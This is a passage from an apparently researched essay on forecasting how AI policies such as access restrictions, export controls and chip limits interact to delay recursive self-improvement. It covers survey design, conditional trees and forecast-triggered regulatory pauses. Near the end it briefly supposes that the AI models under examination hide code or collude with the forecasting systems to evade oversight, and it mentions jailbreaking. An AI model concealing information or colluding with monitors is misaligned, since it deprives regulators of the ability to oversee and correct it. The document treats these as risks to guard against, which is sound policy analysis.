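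RSI would still arrive more than two and a half years later than without the agreement. The agreement would appear to succeed in a forecast with a three-year deadline and to have no effect in one with a five-year deadline. Neither forecast would show that governments had lost 16 months in which to notice and respond. The example may exaggerate the danger, because companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for research, and they would need time to reorganise their data centres.

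Limiting chip production as well would reduce the surge. The limit would add nothing to the delay while the agreement held, but after a collapse the last stretch would again take up to 18 months. The limit would help even if both policies ended on the same day, because factories can't immediately produce four years' worth of missing chips. A forecaster who assumed that the agreement would last would miss this main benefit of the chip limit.

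AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for international agreements, presumably so that neither side could gain by leaving. It considers this less important for a slowdown by one country, which would probably last about a year at most. Waiting is also risky, because a government that plans to slow AI later may change its mind.

### What the United States had adopted by December 2026

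Of the four policies, only chip export controls were clearly in force at the start of December 2026.

| Policy | Status |
|---|---|
| Access restriction | One order, covering two Anthropic models, from 12 to 30 June 2026. The government appears to have adopted no general rule against models calling their own interfaces. |
| Model export control | The AI Diffusion Rule created a category for model weights in January 2025. The government stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and removed the category in November 2026. |
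| Chip export control | In force since 2022, with repeated changes. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. |
| Compute limit | The government appears to have adopted no cap on training compute. |

The November chip rule could still change. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS will accept comments on it until 19 January 2027. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2 December 2026) says that BIS will review licence applications case by case and may extend the extra licensing requirements to more countries. How much the rule slows Chinese developers will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

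For 18 days in June, a forecaster counting rules on the books could have said the United States had both an access restriction and a model export control. But nobody had enforced the export control category for model weights for a year. The workshop's 60% probability with both policies would have been useless then, because the participants were presumably imagining policies that worked.

The participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance "by 2027". If that meant before the year began, only four weeks were left when Dechert's article appeared, and the United States was almost certainly not going to adopt them in time. That outcome fits the forecast but is weak evidence for it, since someone who had said 1% or 30% would also have expected it. It provides no evidence about the 71%, which applies only if the United States adopts API restrictions.

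## Designing a forecast that can detect interaction

Even a perfect survey can only show whether forecasters expect two policies to interact. Events can't fully test whether they are right, because only one of the four possible combinations of the two policies will occur, and the forecasts for the other three will never resolve. Looking at the outcome can't fix a badly worded question, so most of the design work has to happen before the first forecaster answers.

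### Specifying the event and the policies

A conditional forecast should be as precise as a contract on a betting exchange, according to Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. He lists five components that every such forecast must fix and applies them to a biological disaster. They can be adapted to RSI:

| Component | Example for RSI |
|---|---|
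| Condition | From 1 January 2028 until the deadline, the United States enforces the access restriction and has no model export control |
| Outcome and threshold | An AI system designs and trains a successor that beats it on a named set of research tasks, and no person chooses the experiments or writes the code |
| Deadline | 31 December 2031 |
| Scope | Any developer in any country |
| Role of AI | Named outside evaluators find that the system's own research, rather than extra computing power, produced most of the gain |

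The scope of the forecast question alone can determine whether two policies seem to interact. In the earlier example of pacing and chip export controls, the export controls helped only because a Chinese company would otherwise have reached the threshold first. If the question counted only American developers, the export controls would add nothing.

The definition in the table is still too broad, because a tiny model that trained a slightly better tiny model would satisfy it. Requiring the successor to beat every model available on 1 January 2028 would exclude such cases. Question writers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts useful for decisions, check for false positives like this before they settle on a wording, and for false negatives, where the event happens but the question resolves "No". A false negative is likely if a company achieves RSI in secret,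 so the evaluators need access to unreleased models.

The survey should state each policy's strength, start date and level of enforcement. One way to describe enforcement is to specify a law, including its penalties and budget for inspectors, and let forecasters allow for evasion, lawsuits and repeal. Another is to specify how well the policy works, for example that a restriction blocks 90% of auditors' attempts to get round it. Legislators need the first kind of forecast. The second shows whether the policies would interact if they worked as intended, so including both in the survey makes it possible to separate interaction between the policies' effects from their tendency to fail together.

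### Asking for all four cells

The same people should forecast all four cells, in wording that differs only in which policies are in force. Each single-policy question should say that the other policy is absent, which the workshop's question on API restrictions did not. In percentage points, the interaction is

P(both) − P(first alone) − P(second alone) + P(neither),

and a negative result means synergy on the additive scale.

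If each of the four answers has an independent error of about 5 points, the interaction calculated from them has an error of about 10. But someone who is too pessimistic about AI will usually be too pessimistic in every cell, and because two cells are added and two subtracted, much of that shared error cancels. If the errors in one person's four answers have a correlation of 0.75, the error in the interaction falls from 10 points to 5. This reduction would be lost if different groups forecast different cells.

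The survey also needs more respondents than the five or six who answered a typical workshop question. If forecasters' estimates of the interaction have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of six estimates has a standard error of about 6 points, and the average of 50 has one of about 2. A larger sample measures the group's average opinion more precisely, but that opinion could still be wrong.

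A separate part of the survey should ask forecasters how likely each of the four combinations is to occur, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The questions about effects should hold circumstances fixed, since a government may adopt a policy because the danger has risen. The survey could describe the world on the day of adoption, including how far open models trail closed ones and whether AI has caused a serious accident. It could also ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss settled a tied vote on adoption.

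Finally, each forecaster should explain any interaction she expects. One person may expect synergy because developers will switch to open models, while another believes the routes are independent and merely gets a larger percentage-point reduction from the second policy. Their numbers could be identical, but they would disagree about what happens if open models fall two years behind. The first would then expect much less synergy, which a follow-up question can check.

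### Checking answers before taking medians

Forecasters often contradict themselves on conditional questions. In its conditional trees project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, and for the same probability if some earlier event happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants' initial answers often implied that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. The survey software flagged these answers for revision, and the researchers followed up on any that remained incoherent.

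That check catches little when the condition is unlikely. For the workshop's pair of policies, a 5% chance of adoption and a 60% chance of RSI given adoption imply only that the overall probability of RSI must be at least 3%. A full set of four cells allows a much stricter check. Suppose a forecaster gives these answers:

| Policies adopted | Probability of adoption | Probability of RSI |
|---|---|---|
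| Neither | 80% | 90% |
| Access restriction alone | 8% | 84% |
| Model export control alone | 7% | 80% |
| Both | 5% | 60% |

Weighting each probability of RSI by the chance of its policy scenario gives an overall probability of 87%. If the forecaster had separately said 80%, she would have to change at least one of her answers. This check works for ordinary conditional forecasts. Forecasts for policies imposed by a coin toss needn't average to her overall forecast, but she should be able to explain any difference.

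Analysts should then calculate the interaction for each person before they take a median. In this invented group, every forecaster expects the joint probability to be 10 points lower than the additive rule predicts:

| | Neither | First policy alone | Second policy alone | Both | Both, if reductions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Forecaster B | 90% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
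| Forecaster C | 90% | 55% | 55% | 10% | 20% |
| Median of each cell | 90% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

The additive rule, applied to the medians of the first four columns, gives 30% under both policies together. The median forecast is 40%, so the group seems to expect 10 points of redundancy, even though all three members expect synergy.

### Conditional trees

The conditional trees project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, is the closest published model for such a survey. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions) for about an hour each. Participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI and named earlier events that would change their estimate. Question writers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions, and the institute offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable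 ones.

Eight superforecasters first judged each question in about a minute, then spent around 20 minutes on each of the 13 that passed. McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by their value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her belief. They report it mainly as the share of her uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would shift the forecast a lot. On this measure, the project's questions about 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

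One person's opinion could dominate the results. The top-scoring question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things such as their bank accounts, elections or the internet. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but said that if it happened, his probability of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. Half of his extinction risk therefore lay in futures where the event happened, and the question removed 25% of his uncertainty. Three of the other forecasters said the event wouldn't change their estimates.

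Value of information is a good way to choose warning signs but a poor way to rank policies, because it is lower for policies that are unlikely to pass. With the workshop's figures, learning whether the United States had adopted both policies would remove about 4% of a forecaster's uncertainty about RSI. If the chance of adoption were 50% instead of 5%, it would remove 11%, even with the same 30-point difference. A legislature deciding whether to adopt the policies needs to know that difference.

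In a related project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the researchers presume that their questions about 2030 are not independent, and say they don't know how participants would react if several resolved in a particular way together.

The conditional trees team asked seven superforecasters about combinations of four high-scoring events: the AI lockout, cheap and feasible extinction-level pathogens, an AI disaster that killed over a million people and met an ineffective response, and the shutdown of an expensive AI system that had sought power. Each event could happen or not, which made 16 combinations. The superforecasters gave the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The team made sure that the probabilities of the 16 combinations added up to 100%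 and showed each forecaster the overall extinction risk that their answers implied.

On average, the forecasters put that risk at 0.94%. They estimated it would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. In the separate single-question surveys, the AI disaster alone multiplied the risk by an average of 23.2. This looks like extreme redundancy, since all four events together seem to raise the risk less than one of them does alone.

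The comparison is invalid because the two figures are different kinds of average. The 23.2 is the average of each forecaster's multiplier, while the 10.7 is the ratio of the average probabilities. Suppose an event raises one forecaster's estimate from 0.1% to 10% and leaves another's at 1%. The average multiplier is 50.5, but the average probability rises only tenfold, from 0.55% to 5.5%. The single-event question also covered futures in which the other three events happened, the same ambiguity as in the workshop's 67%. The institute has published the survey data, so an analyst could calculate the interactions for each forecaster.

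Even then, forecasters would learn little about policies from the results. The researchers required only that the events change the forecast, not that they cause extinction, so two events could look redundant because they are evidence of the same fact about the world. Forecasters can copy the survey's format, but they also need to ask about effects.

### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

A later study by the institute did ask about policies. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%.

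Participants then had to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which raised the median expert's forecast to 1.25%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes two sets of safeguards that participants considered. In the first, governments required leading models to have closed weights, and companies added protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). In the second, major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With both sets in place, the forecast fell to 0.4%.

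This joint figure alone can't show whether the safeguards interact. Suppose each one would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.75% by itself. The additive rule would predict 0.25% with both in place, so the experts' 0.4% would indicate redundancy. Multiplying the risk ratios would predict 0.45%, so 0.4% would indicate slight synergy. If each safeguard removed a fixed share of only the risk above the 0.3% baseline, the prediction would be 0.51%, and the synergy would look stronger.

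The first set of safeguards also includes closed weights and protections against jailbreaking, which probably depend on each other. Users who can download a model's weights can often remove its jailbreaking protections, so those protections should work much better when the weights are closed. This resembles the workshop's combination of API restrictions and model export controls. Because the study treated the two policies as one package, its results don't show how they interact, which is the interaction that would be most useful to people who study RSI.

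A major strength of the study is that it fixed AI's capability before it varied the safeguards, so forecasters could be wrong about when a capability would arrive without spoiling their conditional forecasts. For example, most expected AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

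Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people do laboratory work. Superforecasters were more accurate than biosecurity and virology experts. Participants' estimates of epidemic risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. A survey on RSI should therefore include both superforecasters and subject experts, and record everyone's answers before any discussion, because the spread of the original answers shows how much people really disagree.

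### Combining judgement with simulation

Human forecasters can take account of things that no growth model includes, such as a hostile court or a minister who dislikes a policy. But they get tired, and a survey of four policies has 16 combinations to forecast. A simulation can forecast all of them consistently in seconds, but its equations may determine the interaction before anyone enters any data. In the production function for AI research, for instance, the choice of one exponent determined whether limits on compute and AI labour reinforced each other.

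Epidemiologists can compare mathematical models with expert judgment on real outcomes. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* compares model predictions with those of 15 experts. About half of the interviews were with people who were in the outbreak area or had recently been there. It reports that the experts correctly identified the health zone at highest risk in one month, but that their accuracy varied between months and zones. Each forecast covered a single month, so the researchers soon had many results to score, whereas forecasters of RSI under two policies will have one result, perhaps after a decade.

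It is probably best to ask people for the inputs and combine them in a simulation. Suppose a forecaster's median for the arrival of RSI is six years from now, with a log standard deviation of 0.8, and the deadline is in ten years. She thinks each of two policies would double the wait if it worked. She gives each a 70% chance of working and, because they would share an enforcement agency, puts the chance that both work at 60% and the chance that both fail at 20%.

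| | Neither policy | One policy | Both policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies certain to work | 74% | 41% | 14% |
| With her chances of failure | 74% | 51% | 31% |
| As above, but the policies overlap completely | 74% | 51% | 48% |

Including her political judgement more than doubles the joint probability, from 14% to 31%. In the last row, the second policy is assumed to add nothing if the first is working. This assumption raises the joint probability by another 17 points without changing any single-policy forecast, so analysts have to ask about the model's structure as well as its inputs. If she sees a one-in-four chance that the policies overlap completely, and otherwise expects the slowdowns to multiply, the joint probability is about 35%.

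The analyst should also forecast the joint cell directly before she sees the simulation's result. If she said 20%, either one of her inputs is wrong or she has a reason to expect synergy that the simulation omits, such as developers switching between routes. In the second case, she can add that mechanism and run the simulation again, though the two numbers may never agree exactly.

### Choosing policies when the interaction stays unknown

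A government may have to act before anyone can estimate the joint cell. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, responds to uncertainty about RSI by proposing policies that perform well across a range of plausible trajectories.

Take the four-cell table from the first section, where RSI had a 40% chance with neither policy, 30% with the access restriction alone, 32% with the model export control alone, and 10%, 22% or 30% with both. Suppose each policy costs as much as a 6-point increase in the risk of RSI. The net benefits, in percentage points, are then:

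| Policies adopted | If both give 10% | If both give 22% | If both give 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access restriction alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model export control alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 18 | 6 | −2 |

A government that wants the best worst case should adopt only the access restriction, which yields 4 points however the policies interact. One that wants to avoid large missed opportunities should adopt both policies, because it would never do more than 6 points worse than the best available choice, whereas the access restriction alone could do 14 points worse. Both rules are reasonable ways to be robust, so wanting a robust choice doesn't determine which option to adopt. The choice also depends on which columns the analyst considers plausible. If she left out the first column, the missed-opportunity rule would favour the access restriction alone.

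Robust choice works better for policies whose value doesn't depend on the disputed cell. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research AI has automated, how much compute AI-directed experiments use, or how much improvement comes from AI's ideas. They also warn that AI research agents have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code and models. Reporting rules and better security would be useful in every column of the table. But these measures may be robust only because they are modest, and a government could adopt all of them and still leave the probability of RSI close to 40%.

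### Forecasts as triggers for regulation

Abaluck proposes monitoring the risk continuously instead of relying on one forecast years ahead. An outside agency would give several AI forecasting systems read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. The systems would estimate the probability of dangerous events, including RSI, over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming that current and planned research continued. If the probability rose above a set level, regulators would pause development. They would lift the pause once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period.

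A regulator could use these forecasts to add policies one at a time, without having to predict their joint effect. She would impose an access restriction, watch the forecast, and add a compute limit if the risk was still too high. But this can fail when synergy is strongest. If developers can switch between hosted and open models, restricting either one alone may barely move the forecast. A regulator who dropped each policy that seemed ineffective would never try both together. Adding policies gradually is also dangerous if someone might release a model's weights in the meantime.

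Language models may not forecast well enough yet. Abaluck finds that the best ones now roughly match the median member of the public but remain worse than superforecasters. He proposes testing them on events that resolve more often, such as a future model's benchmark scores, and adding human forecasts until the models catch up. But a good record on benchmark scores is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting RSI. The record is also harder to judge because a high forecast triggers a pause, and then nobody learns whether RSI would have happened.

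Companies might hide information from the forecasting systems to avoid a pause, and the AI models being examined might hide code or collude with those systems. Abaluck suggests severe penalties for concealment and a varied set of forecasting systems whose identities the companies don't know. He concedes that regulators probably couldn't entirely prevent the models from evading examination.

The risk level that triggers a pause is also hard to choose. Abaluck considers a 10% risk of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable but leaves lower thresholds to further analysis. He mentions the largest of the separate risks as one possible headline figure, but this could understate the combined risk. If there were two independent 6% risks of extinction, the chance that at least one occurs would be 11.6%, but the headline figure would be 6%.

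For RSI, the forecast should be conditional on research continuing rather than on a model's release, since a company could reach the threshold with a model it never releases. As Abaluck acknowledges, such a forecast can show that some action is needed, but not which action would work. A regulator choosing between one policy and two would still need forecasts for all four cells.
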